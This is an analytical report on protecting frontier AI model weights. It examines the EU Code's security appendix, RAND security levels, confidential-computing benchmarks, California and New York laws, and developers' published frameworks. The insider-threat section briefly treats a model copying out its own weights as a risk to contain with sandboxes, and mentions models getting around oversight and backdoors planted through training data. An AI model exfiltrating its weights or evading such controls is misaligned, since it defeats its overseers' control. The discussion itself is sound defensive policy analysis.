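The Code does not settle how "as appropriate" applies to a particular control. Signatories could agree on a common reading in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and the Commission describes as a way to apply the Code coherently. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between.

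### The company network (Appendix 4.1)

A thief who wants the weights may start with an employee's ordinary account or laptop, so Appendix 4.1 covers the developer's whole network. The first control combines several checks on the people and devices that connect to it. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, so a stolen password is not enough. 802.1X is a standard for checking devices before they join the network. Under "zero trust", the system checks every request, including those from inside the network. Signatories must also restrict shared accounts, enforce strong passwords, protect wireless networks as well as wired ones, and keep guests on a separate network. An attacker can still get past these checks by taking over a laptop after its owner has logged in.

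Email filters protect against phishing, a common method of attack. RAND cites Operation Aurora, in which attackers used a targeted phishing campaign to compromise trade secrets at Google and other US companies. Filters do not stop attackers from using phone calls, messages to private accounts or bribery.

Signatories must also have policies on removable media such as USB drives, which can introduce malicious software or be used to take files out. A written policy will not stop someone determined to break it, and the Code does not require developers to disable USB ports.

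The last control is regular software updates, which close flaws that the software's makers have already fixed. According to RAND, the breach of the password company LastPass began when an attacker exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix became available. Updating the company's own machines would not have closed that route. Updates also do not protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about, and RAND expects capable attackers to have several of these at any time.

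Most of these controls are ordinary good practice, but their wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. RAND ties zero trust to a US government scale, from "Traditional" at SL1 to "Optimal" at SL4. The Code requires zero trust without specifying a stage, so two signatories could both claim to have it even if one's system is much weaker than the other's.

### The weights themselves (Appendix 4.2)

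Appendix 4.2 starts with a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights. Developers make many copies because they save the model at intervals during training in case a run fails, and they make more for testing and for each data centre that serves customers. RAND warns that a thief can still succeed against otherwise comprehensive security if a less secure copy exists somewhere. Developers can use the registry to identify what they have to protect, but it does not reduce the number of copies or include any unrecorded ones.

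To catch unrecorded copies, signatories must control access on devices that store weights and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices (those the company does not administer). The objective is to prevent such copying, but an alert can do that only if someone has time to act on it. For example, a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 2.2 hours, so a security team on duty could step in. At 100 gigabits per second, a realistic speed inside a data centre, it takes 80 seconds. A person would probably react too late, so the system would have to block the transfer automatically. An attacker with full control of a managed device might also switch off its alerts before copying the weights.

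Signatories must encrypt weights in storage and in transit, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so even a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years on average to find the right one. Someone who steals a disk or intercepts a transfer therefore can't read the weights without the key.

The Code requires developers to keep the encryption keys for model weights on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys separately from the disk and can withhold them if the computer's startup software has changed. This stops a thief from copying the key along with the encrypted file. The TPM gives less protection once the computer is running, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder who controls it may be able to read the decrypted weights.

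A TPM is also tied to a single machine, so a developer with thousands of servers may prefer a central key management system, which RAND includes at SL2. Measure 6.2 would allow this if the system also prevented unauthorised access, but the developer would have to explain the choice in its Model Report.

Under the next control, signatories may decrypt weights only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. This keeps decrypted weights out of temporary files and off drives that are later discarded, provided the developer also prevents software from saving the contents of memory to disk, as some crash-reporting tools do. But an administrator or intruder who can read the memory of a running machine can still copy the weights.

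Confidential computing addresses this risk. The model runs in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts this area's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. Before sending the weights, the developer can check a signed record of the software that the hardware has loaded, a step called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that extends this protection to graphics processors (GPUs) and the links between them.

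Confidential computing can keep out a cloud provider's staff or an intruder who controls the host machine, but it does not make the approved software safe. If that software has a flaw that lets a user extract the weights, attestation will only confirm that the flawed version is running. An insider who can approve new versions could also approve a malicious one.

The final control in this part covers physical access. Signatories must restrict data centres and other sensitive workplaces to people who need to be there. They must also regularly check these sites for intruders and unauthorised devices. This makes it harder to remove a disk or attach spying equipment. An authorised technician could still do either, and the Code does not require an escort. RAND does not include supervised access for everyone until SL5.

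### Is confidential computing practical?

In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND did not yet consider it ready for production. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it now only slightly slows a model running on a single machine, but this may not hold for training at frontier scale.

Chrapek and Copik (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that NVIDIA's H100 GPUs lost 4–8% of their throughput, the amount of text they produce per second. The loss shrank with longer inputs and larger batches of requests. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200, using a model with 8 billion parameters. This happens because encryption slows data moving into and out of the GPU, and that delay matters less when the GPU has more calculation to do.

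*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that confidential computing caused a fairly stable performance loss on a single H100, but the larger of the two models tested could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than it handled without this protection. A developer might therefore need extra machines at busy times even if the average loss is modest.

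Asad and Grunseid tested hardware closer to what a frontier developer would use. Their machine had eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with enough combined memory for the trillion-parameter model in the example above, although the largest model they tested had 397 billion parameters. Turning on confidential computing reduced throughput by about 1–3% on well-configured systems and by 30–40% with standard software. Much of the larger loss arose because the software waited for each step's output to cross the encrypted link before continuing. Moving this transfer to a separate process largely solved the problem, but the fix was not yet standard in the software they tested.

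Training was slower because GPUs constantly exchange results and the hardware has to encrypt those exchanges. Training steps took 11% and 13% longer in two tests, and 24% longer in a third that used a more compact number format. A 13% slowdown would add about 12 days to a 90-day training run.

The test results may well not hold for frontier developers, who train on many machines at once, because the tests used only one. Confidential computing blocks the direct transfers that GPUs in different machines normally use. The data has to pass through each machine's main processor instead, over an encrypted path that carried only about 10 gigabytes per second in the tests. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow a large training run. They expect a new hardware standard, TDISP, to allow direct transfers, but the equipment they used did not yet support it.

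Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in low figures, though Chrapek and Copik's results at ETH Zurich also suggest a modest overhead for running models. More importantly, Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the system was secure.

On this evidence, a large developer would struggle to argue that confidential computing is too slow for a model it serves from single machines. The argument is stronger for large training runs. If the AI Office accepts it for those runs, the weights may remain readable in memory during months of training, and the developer will rely more on its other controls.

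### Using the weights without taking them (Appendix 4.3)

Appendix 4.3 covers the risk that someone extracts the weights by exploiting an interface, the software through which people use a closed model.

Signatories must explicitly authorise the people and programs that need access, enforce this with multi-factor authentication and recheck the permissions at least every six months. The rechecks remove old permissions that an attacker could exploit, but an engineer who changes jobs the day after one could keep the old access for almost six months unless the developer removes it sooner. The Code also allows one authorised person to act alone. RAND's SL3 includes multiparty authorisation for sensitive actions, so a thief would have to deceive or recruit more than one person.

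The developer must also check interface software for flaws and leaks, either through its security team or with automated tools. Automated reviews must be at least as strict as the strictest ones the developer uses for other sensitive code, so a developer with weak automated checks is held to a low standard. RAND's approach at SL3 is to keep the code that accesses the weights simple and use as little outside software as possible, so that there are fewer flaws for reviewers to miss.

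Limits on output rate work because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, the terabyte that took 2.2 hours to copy would take about 93 days. That limit would still leave plenty of room for customers' answers. In one of Asad and Grunseid's busiest tests, the eight-GPU machine produced about 5,700 tokens a second, which is about 0.2 megabits per second at roughly four bytes per token.

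The limit has to apply to the combined output of the developer's machines. If 1,000 servers each held a copy of the model and could each send 1 megabit per second, a thief who controlled them all could take a different thousandth of the file from each and finish in 2.2 hours. The thief could also compress the weights to half a byte each, which would cut the 93 days to about 46 with some loss of quality. Slowing a theft also helps the defender only if someone notices it, and advanced attackers often stay hidden for years.

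RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and seriously disruptive. The figures above support the first view where a model only sends text to customers. The second view is stronger for research, where engineers may need to move whole models between machines.

The Code mentions rate limiting only as an example of how to harden an interface, so a signatory could use another method without departing from the list. The Code also accepts limits set in software, which an intruder with administrator rights might remove.

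Finally, signatories must limit how many people can access the weights without going through a hardened interface. This leaves attackers fewer accounts to steal and fewer employees to bribe. The Code doesn't specify a number, and RAND's experts could not agree on one. A company that cut the number from 1,000 to 900 would satisfy the wording of the measure but do little to achieve its objective.

### Insiders, including the model (Appendix 4.4)

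Developers must run background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain read or write access to unreleased weights. They must also check people with access to the systems that control permissions, since an administrator who never uses a model might still be able to grant access to it. Checks can expose a false identity or past misconduct, but they cannot show whether someone with a clean record will later give in to a bribe or a threat. The Code does not specify how often to repeat them.

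Training staff to recognise and report insider threats may help catch some of the people whom checks miss. For example, a colleague might notice that someone keeps asking for files unrelated to their work. The training only works if employees are willing to report each other, and it is unlikely to expose a careful spy whose job already involves the weights.

Signatories must use sandboxes to guard against a model copying out its own weights. A sandbox is an isolated environment that separates the code a model runs from the rest of the company's systems, so a model in a well-built one cannot reach the storage that holds its weights or send them elsewhere. The protection depends on the sandbox having no exploitable flaws and on what the developer allows through it. A model that maintains the company's infrastructure needs wider access than one that solves self-contained programming problems,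 and each extra permission adds a possible way out. Appendix 4.3 requires the developer to explicitly authorise software as well as people, so the developer should at least have decided which systems with access to the weights an AI agent may use.

The last control is to check training data for signs of tampering, which could reveal an attempt to plant a backdoor. It would not detect direct changes to the finished weights. The stated objective is to reduce the risk of sabotage to both training and use, so a developer that only checks its data has arguably not done enough. Cryptographic signatures on the weights would be an obvious addition, but Appendix 4 does not mention them.

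### How the list compares with RAND's levels

Appendix 4 combines controls from several of RAND's levels. RAND lists multi-factor authentication at SL1, a separate guest network at SL2, 802.1X at SL3 and confidential computing at SL4. Each RAND level includes everything from the levels below it. The table compares the main protections with RAND's benchmarks for SL3 and SL4.

| Protection | EU list | RAND's SL3 | RAND's SL4 |
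|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | Registry of all copies; alerts on copying to unmanaged devices | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage with reduced communication |
| Access to weights | Named people and programs; recheck at least every six months | Multiparty authorisation for sensitive actions | Time-buffered review |
| Output | Hardened interfaces, for example with rate limits | Limit on queries from the same credentials | Hardware-enforced limits on output rate |
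| Weights in use | Confidential computing, as appropriate | No confidential computing | Confidential computing, when available |
| Physical access | Required staff only; regular inspections | Frequent sweeps for intruders; routine sweeps for devices | More guarding; no devices near the equipment |
| Suppliers | No specific control | Supplier security in line with the developer's own | Stricter standards for software; audited hardware |
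| Independent security layers | No set number | Two | Four |

A signatory that implemented only the listed controls would probably fall short of SL3. The missing supplier controls matter because a corrupted update from a trusted company can arrive through an approved channel. Independent layers matter because, at SL3, RAND assumes that attackers have some access or knowledge the developer did not expect, so the defence has to hold even if one layer fails.

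These omissions do not allow a signatory to ignore the risks, because even the minimum Security Goal calls for protection close to SL3. RAND also warns that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Better encryption, for example, will not stop an attacker from bribing someone who is allowed to decrypt the weights.

Controls on files and output rates do little to protect research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

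The leading developers may already have had many of the listed controls when the Code appeared. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, which works on protection against the most capable states, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4. Her estimate is an informed guess because, as she acknowledged, companies do not publish this information. If she was right, the basic controls in Appendix 4.1 required little new work from these companies, and confidential computing was probably the most demanding control.

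## The duty in California and New York to publish and follow a security plan

California and New York require each large frontier developer to write down how it secures unreleased weights, publish the description and follow it. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own plan. Neither state sets a minimum level of protection or has a list of controls like the EU Code's.

### What the plan must cover

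Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties (section 22757.12(a)(7)).

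A framework that described only defences against outside thieves would leave out most of what the item requires. But the item does not require a developer to describe how it would stop someone from breaking in and running the model on the developer's servers, because doing so neither modifies nor transfers the weights.

It is also unclear whether the item covers a model that copies out its own weights, because "parties" usually means people or organisations. The EU Code, by contrast, expressly treats such a model as an insider threat. Another item partly addresses this risk by requiring the framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

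SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and it defines that risk to include risk from the "storage" of a model. A developer therefore could not easily argue that badly stored weights fall outside the framework's scope.

The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. This gives the developer a reason to compare its security with a scale such as RAND's, but it does not have to reach any particular level. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

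### How a company's own promise becomes binding

A company that ignores its own safety policy does not necessarily break any law. The expert working group that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 made this point with the example of a developer that releases a model without following its published protocol. The Assembly committee quotes the passage.

SB 53 requires large developers to "implement" and "comply with" their own frameworks, and section 22757.15 lists failure to comply among the violations that carry a civil penalty.

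If a developer promises in its framework that two authorised employees will approve every copy of the weights, and one engineer makes a copy alone, the developer has broken its framework. The Attorney General would not have to show that anyone stole the copy, that the breach caused harm, or that two-person approval was a sensible rule. The severity of the violation affects the size of the penalty.

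How much the state can enforce therefore depends on how the developer words its promises. A court can check whether two people approved a copy of the weights, but it would struggle to decide whether a developer had kept access suitably limited. A developer promises very little if it says only that it "aims" to limit access.

### Reviewing and changing the plan

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". SB 53 does not specify when that is, and the developer need not publish the review's findings, so it could keep the same security plan for years while its models became much more attractive to thieves. The main check is that the framework must describe any criteria that trigger an update. If a developer has promised to strengthen its security when a model reaches a certain capability, it must do so.

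A developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not define "material". Dropping the two-person rule would almost certainly count, while replacing one key management system with an equivalent probably would not.

The developer does not need the state's approval for the change, and its justification does not have to be good. It could write that two-person approval slowed its research too much, which would be embarrassing but would probably satisfy the law. But the developer could not claim that the change left its security just as strong if it knew otherwise, because SB 53 also bans false statements.

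### False and misleading statements

Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to official documents, so on their face both cover blog posts, interviews and testimony to legislators.

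This matters for weight security because outsiders can rarely check a company's claims about it. Customers can test how a model answers questions, but they cannot see who has access to its weights.

The rule exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption would probably protect a developer that searched its systems thoroughly, announced that it encrypts every copy of its weights, and then discovered an unencrypted copy on a forgotten server. A developer that made the same announcement without searching might sincerely have believed it, but would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. The Assembly committee lists this exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to opposition.

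A developer can still leave a weakness undisclosed, as long as the omission does not make its other statements misleading. Readers of a framework therefore have some assurance that its claims are honest, but not that it discloses every weakness.

### Redaction

A full account of how a company protects its weights would also help a thief. SB 53 therefore allows a developer to redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described developers as publishing their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property".

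The developer must say what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, it could explain that it removed the transfer speeds that trigger an alarm because an attacker could stay just below them. Readers would still learn that the developer monitors transfers.

A developer probably still has to keep a promise that it redacts from its published framework, because the redacted passage is still part of the framework it must follow. But the Attorney General has to see the passage before enforcing it, and SB 53 does not expressly grant a right to the full text. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. Under SB 53, the state would probably have to use its general investigative powers or obtain the text in a lawsuit.

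The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the rule required too much disclosure. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduces, they argued that the law should exempt sensitive information instead of making companies justify each redaction. They cited the working group's advice that developers should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after warning those who can fix them.

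Their concern is reasonable, but it is weaker for the framework than for a report on a particular flaw. The developer decides how much detail to write in the framework and can leave the most sensitive controls in internal documents. It may prefer to do so, because a redacted promise needs a justification and still binds the company, while a control that appears only in an internal manual may need no justification and may not be binding. Redaction is better for the public, because readers can tell that something is missing and the state may be able to enforce the redacted promise.

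### What New York copied and what it added

New York's text is so similar to California's because of negotiations that followed the bill's passage. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that after the legislature passes a bill, the governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with its sponsors and legislative leaders. City & State (2025) reported that Governor Hochul opened the talks on RAISE with a proposal "nearly verbatim to California SB 53". At first, legislators could not accept weakening their bill so much, and their leaders eventually won some changes.

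The table compares SB 53 with the amended act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Provision | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Write, implement, comply with and publish a framework | Same |
| Level of description | "Describes how" the developer "approaches" each subject | "Describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each subject |
| Weight security | Practices to secure unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer | Same wording |
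| Review and changes | Yearly review; publish material changes with a justification within 30 days | Same |
| False statements | Banned, except when made in good faith and reasonable | Same |
| Redaction | Allowed on listed grounds; explain it and keep the full information for five years | Same |
| Breaking one's own framework | Civil penalty | Civil penalty, with a higher maximum for repeat violations |
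| Conflict with a federal contract | The act gives way where the conflict is strict | No such clause |
| Interpretation | Courts must read the act liberally to achieve its purposes | No such clause |
| New disclosure requirements | No general power to add them by rule | The state may add reporting and publication requirements by rule |

The most important difference for weight security is New York's phrase "in detail". California's legislators seem to have chosen their lighter wording deliberately, because the trade groups thanked them in their letter for changing the level of detail required in the framework. New York's legislators had seen California's text and required more detail. New York's word "handles" also suggests an account of what the developer actually does, whereas California's "approaches" could mean the developer's general attitude.

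A single sentence about limiting access to authorised staff might therefore be enough in California but not in New York. Developers will probably find it easier to maintain one framework than two, so New York's wording may set the level of detail for both states from January 2027. The extra detail may also lead to more redactions, because more of the framework could help attackers.

New York could strengthen the duty further by making rules. One example in the act is a rule requiring developers to send their frameworks to the state, which might give officials access to more than the public version. But all the act's examples concern sharing information. The act only requires developers to describe their security and follow the description, so a rule requiring every developer to reach SL3 would be hard to justify as a way of implementing it.

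New York's separate disclosure statement does not have to describe security unless the state asks for that information. It identifies the developer, its offices, its major owners and the people officials should contact. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners.

### How a duty to protect became a duty to describe

The vetoed SB 1047 would have regulated security more directly, by requiring a developer to implement "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before it started training a covered model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 version, these protections would have had to prevent unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. They would also have had to be appropriate to the risks,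 including those from "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, often state-backed attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time.

A forum post, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, called that phrase the bill's biggest flaw. The difficulty is real, since RAND concluded in the same year that nobody could yet reliably stop the most capable states. But the duty was to provide appropriate protection, so a court could have asked what a careful developer would have done, even if no developer could have stopped the attack.

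New York's 2025 bill required a written plan and set a standard for the protections in it. Print A, a version published by the New York State Senate, required a large developer to implement a protocol describing "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". If carried out successfully, these protections had to "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". The first print, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, has almost exactly the same clause. The legislature passed a later version, print B, in June 2025 and kept the requirement of reasonable protection.

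In court, California could have argued under SB 1047 that a developer's security was inadequate, whatever its plan promised. New York could have argued under the 2025 text that the protections in the plan were unreasonable. Under the current laws, either state can argue that a developer failed to describe its security properly or did not follow that description, but not that accurately described security is too weak.

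The change also narrowed the duty in other ways. Print A covered every frontier model "within the large developer's control", so it did not matter what counted as "unreleased". It also covered access and misuse, which would include an intruder running the model without copying it. Finally, it required developers to write commitments specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had kept them, which would have made vague promises much harder to defend.

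The current laws are stricter than print A on a few points. They require a developer to justify material changes, whereas print A required it only to publish the revised protocol. Print A also banned false or misleading statements only if the developer made them "knowingly". The current rule has no such condition, so a careless statement can violate it. However, unlike print A, the current rule does not expressly cover omissions.

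Newsom's stated reasons for the veto explain little of this. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, which might give the public false confidence while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. None of these objections was about securing weights, and he wrote in the same message that "proactive guardrails should be implemented". SB 53 still focuses on the largest models, so his first objection applies to it too.

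The reasons for requiring disclosure came later. The working group emphasised transparency, and California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so it wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding. This is a good reason to make every large developer publish a framework, but not a reason for the law to accept whatever level of security the framework describes. The statutes standardise which subjects developers must address far more than what they must say about them.

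Both legislatures recognised that disclosure would not be enough, stating in their findings that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This is close to the standard in the earlier bills, but it appears only in the findings, and neither act penalises a developer simply for failing to take due care.

### Three developers

A developer's framework might contain only a short paragraph on weight security, promising to encrypt the weights, limit access to authorised employees and watch for suspicious copying or changes, while 500 employees have access. The framework mentions theft, tampering and insiders, so California's Attorney General would struggle to call it incomplete, even with the instruction to read the act liberally. New York would have a better case, because the paragraph hardly describes anything "in detail". But if New York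 won, the developer would only have to describe its security more fully. It could disclose that 500 people have access and change nothing else. If one of them then stole the weights, the developer would not have broken its framework, provided it had done the few things it promised.

A more careful developer promises to give no more than 20 people access to its weights and to remove access within a day when someone changes jobs. An internal check finds that 35 people have access because managers forgot to remove old permissions. Far fewer people are in a position to steal the weights than at the first company, yet this developer has clearly broken its framework and the first has not. Any public claim that it was complying would also be false. It might escape liability for that claim if it had reasonably relied on a faulty access report, but the good-faith exemption applies only to statements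 and would not excuse giving access to the extra 15 people.

Because companies must follow the plans they publish, they have a reason to promise less than they actually do. Trade groups wanted at least 60 days to correct violations and a focus on material failures, but SB 53 includes neither. Lawyers will probably prefer to limit access to the weights to 50 people rather than 20, or to give no number at all. Some developers may still make specific promises to reassure customers, or to use one document in both the United States and Europe. If a company copied its EU Security Goal into its framework, the Attorneys General of both states could enforce that goal, even though neither state required the company to include it.

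A developer that relaxes its security before a launch may not have to disclose the change until after the launch. Suppose it drops its two-person rule on 1 March so that engineers can copy a new model to more data centres, and releases the model on 10 March. It has until 31 March to publish the revised framework and its justification, so the published framework may still include the two-person rule for three weeks after the launch.

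It is debatable whether the old promise binds the developer during that period. In the developer's favour, the statutes define a framework as "documented" protocols, not published ones, and the 30-day period implies that a developer can change its framework before publishing the change. But the statutes also require the developer to publish the framework it follows, and leaving the old version online as though it still applied could be a misleading statement about compliance. The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day of release, summarising the steps it took to meet its framework for that model. It could not truthfully claim in that report to have followed the two-person rule throughout.

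The developer's safest course would be to publish the weaker plan and its reasons on 1 March, before anyone copied the weights alone. It could then release the model on 10 March without breaking the framework duty in either state. Under New York's 2025 text, the Attorney General could still have argued that the remaining protections were unreasonable.

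## What developers have published about protecting weights

Under the state laws, a developer's own published promises largely determine what a court can enforce. So far the leading companies have promised fairly little about weights. OpenAI lists its controls without specifying which outside attackers they should stop. Google ties its protection to RAND's security levels but allows itself to accept less. Anthropic has described defences against non-state attackers in a 2025 report, but that report covers its voluntary policy.

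### Legal frameworks and voluntary ones

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic calls the plan the Frontier Compliance Framework and says it covers "how we protect model weights". The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

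OpenAI also keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its voluntary one. Its undated *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework for SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code, while its voluntary Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, notes that Google appears to use one document for both legal compliance and its voluntary commitments, and describes the other companies' separation as unnecessary.

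SB 53 requires a developer to follow its frontier AI framework and justify material changes to it. Anthropic rewrote its separate voluntary policy in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised the company for retreating from its commitments to pause development. If Anthropic had also weakened a security promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, SB 53 would probably not have required a justification. When Anthropic announced its SB 53 framework, it wrote that the law ensures that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", but this is true only of commitments that a company includes in that framework.

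It is unclear whether the rewrite changed how well Anthropic must protect its weights. In a summary updated in July 2026, Anthropic still describes capability thresholds that trigger required security measures, but the summary does not compare the new requirements with the old ones.

An Attorney General could argue that a voluntary policy is part of the framework required by law, because the statutes define a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI has made this argument easier by writing that its two documents "together describe" its practices. But each company has clearly designated one document for compliance, and a court may be reluctant to penalise a company for publishing a second. The ban on misleading statements is a safer basis for a case, since it applies to claims about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

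Meta and xAI have both replaced their frameworks since SB 53 took effect. Meta announced what it called a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" on 8 April 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the measures depend on which risk threshold a model reaches. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta applied these thresholds and found that the model reached "high risk" before mitigation. Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

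xAI (2025) stated in a framework dated 30 December 2025 that it complied with SB 53. xAI (2026) replaced this with a version that took effect on 30 June 2026.

Microsoft and Amazon also have safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes both in its comparison of 12 companies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and treats weight security as one of the elements these policies share. The French company Mistral is further behind, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that it publish a full safety framework.

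### Three accounts of weight security

The table compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published. The Anthropic column draws on the company's July 2026 summary and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards it introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a level on Anthropic's scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
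|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 and July 2026 | Undated | 17 April 2026 |
| Attackers | Non-state attackers | Insiders; no class of outside attacker | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, from Level 2+ |
| Level claimed | ASL-3 | None | 2+, 3 or 4, based on RAND's scale |
| Main controls | Limits on outgoing data; two-party authorisation; control of staff devices and software changes | Encryption; access controls; rate limits; sandboxes; staff screening | Examples for 2+ include insider-risk teams, background checks, sandboxes and simulated attacks |
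| Trigger for stronger protection | Capability and usage thresholds | None specific to weight security | Critical capability levels |
| State attackers | Not the target of ASL-3 | Not mentioned | Possible interest acknowledged for cyber models, but higher security judged too costly |

OpenAI and Google do not mark any passages as redacted, so they have no redactions to explain. They seem to have left sensitive details out of the documents instead.

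### OpenAI's list of controls

OpenAI says that it encrypts weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously and restricts access, for example by requiring multi-factor authentication and approval from more than one person. It limits how fast data can leave through interfaces to the weights. It also screens and trains staff, looks for unusual activity and runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default.

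Much of this follows Appendix 4 of the Code, sometimes almost word for word, but OpenAI does not mention a registry of every copy, confidential computing or checks for tampering with training data. It may still have these controls, since it describes the list as non-exhaustive. Requiring approval from several people goes beyond the Code, which lets one authorised person act alone. But OpenAI gives this only as an example of an access control, so the framework does not clearly commit OpenAI to it for every copy of the weights.

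A state could enforce some of these statements. OpenAI says without qualification that it encrypts stored weights, so it would have trouble explaining an unencrypted copy of a model if investigators found one on an old server. Its promise of "regular review" of access is much weaker. The Code requires a review at least every six months, but a company that checked every two years could still call its reviews regular. OpenAI says only that it "may" monitor and log how people are given access, which hardly binds it.

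OpenAI does not say what class of outside attacker its controls should stop, so readers cannot tell whether they are meant for a lone criminal, a crime syndicate or an intelligence agency. OpenAI may specify this in the documents it gives the AI Office, because the Code, unlike SB 53, requires a Security Goal. From January 2027, OpenAI could find it harder to meet New York's requirement to describe security practices "in detail", because its list of controls is only nine sentences long.

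OpenAI also does not tie its security controls to its capability tiers. Its framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model in the top cyber tier could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Such a model would be far more valuable to a thief than one in the bottom tier, but OpenAI does not commit to protecting the top-tier model's weights more strongly. It probably would do so, since it commits to "appropriate" security and a risk-based approach, but the text gives a court little to enforce.

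### Google's levels and exceptions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more specific about how much protection a model needs. Its levels follow the goals of RAND's levels with the same numbers, but not RAND's lists of measures. Google recommends:

- Level 2+ for models that could add severe expected harm through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation
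- Level 3 for a model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past
- Level 4 for a model that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at a similar cost

Google introduced Level 2+ in April 2026. It had previously recommended RAND's SL2 for the first group and now adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". RAND assigns crime syndicates and insiders to SL3, so Google aims to defend against SL3 attackers without committing to SL3. Every signatory of the Code must also plan for these attackers, and several of Google's example measures, such as checking training data for tampering, appear in the Code's Appendix 4. The Code probably influenced the change, although Google does not say so.

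Google lists measures to "prevent unilateral access" among the additions at Level 3, which suggests that one employee acting alone might be able to reach the weights at Level 2+. Google writes that its protection "may commonly exceed" the recommended minimum, but it does not promise this in the framework.

Google says it does not recommend more because it expects weapons-related models to help mainly people with low to medium resources, who are unlikely to have the skills of an OC3 group and so could not easily steal the model. But the thief and the user can be different people. A crime syndicate could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging.

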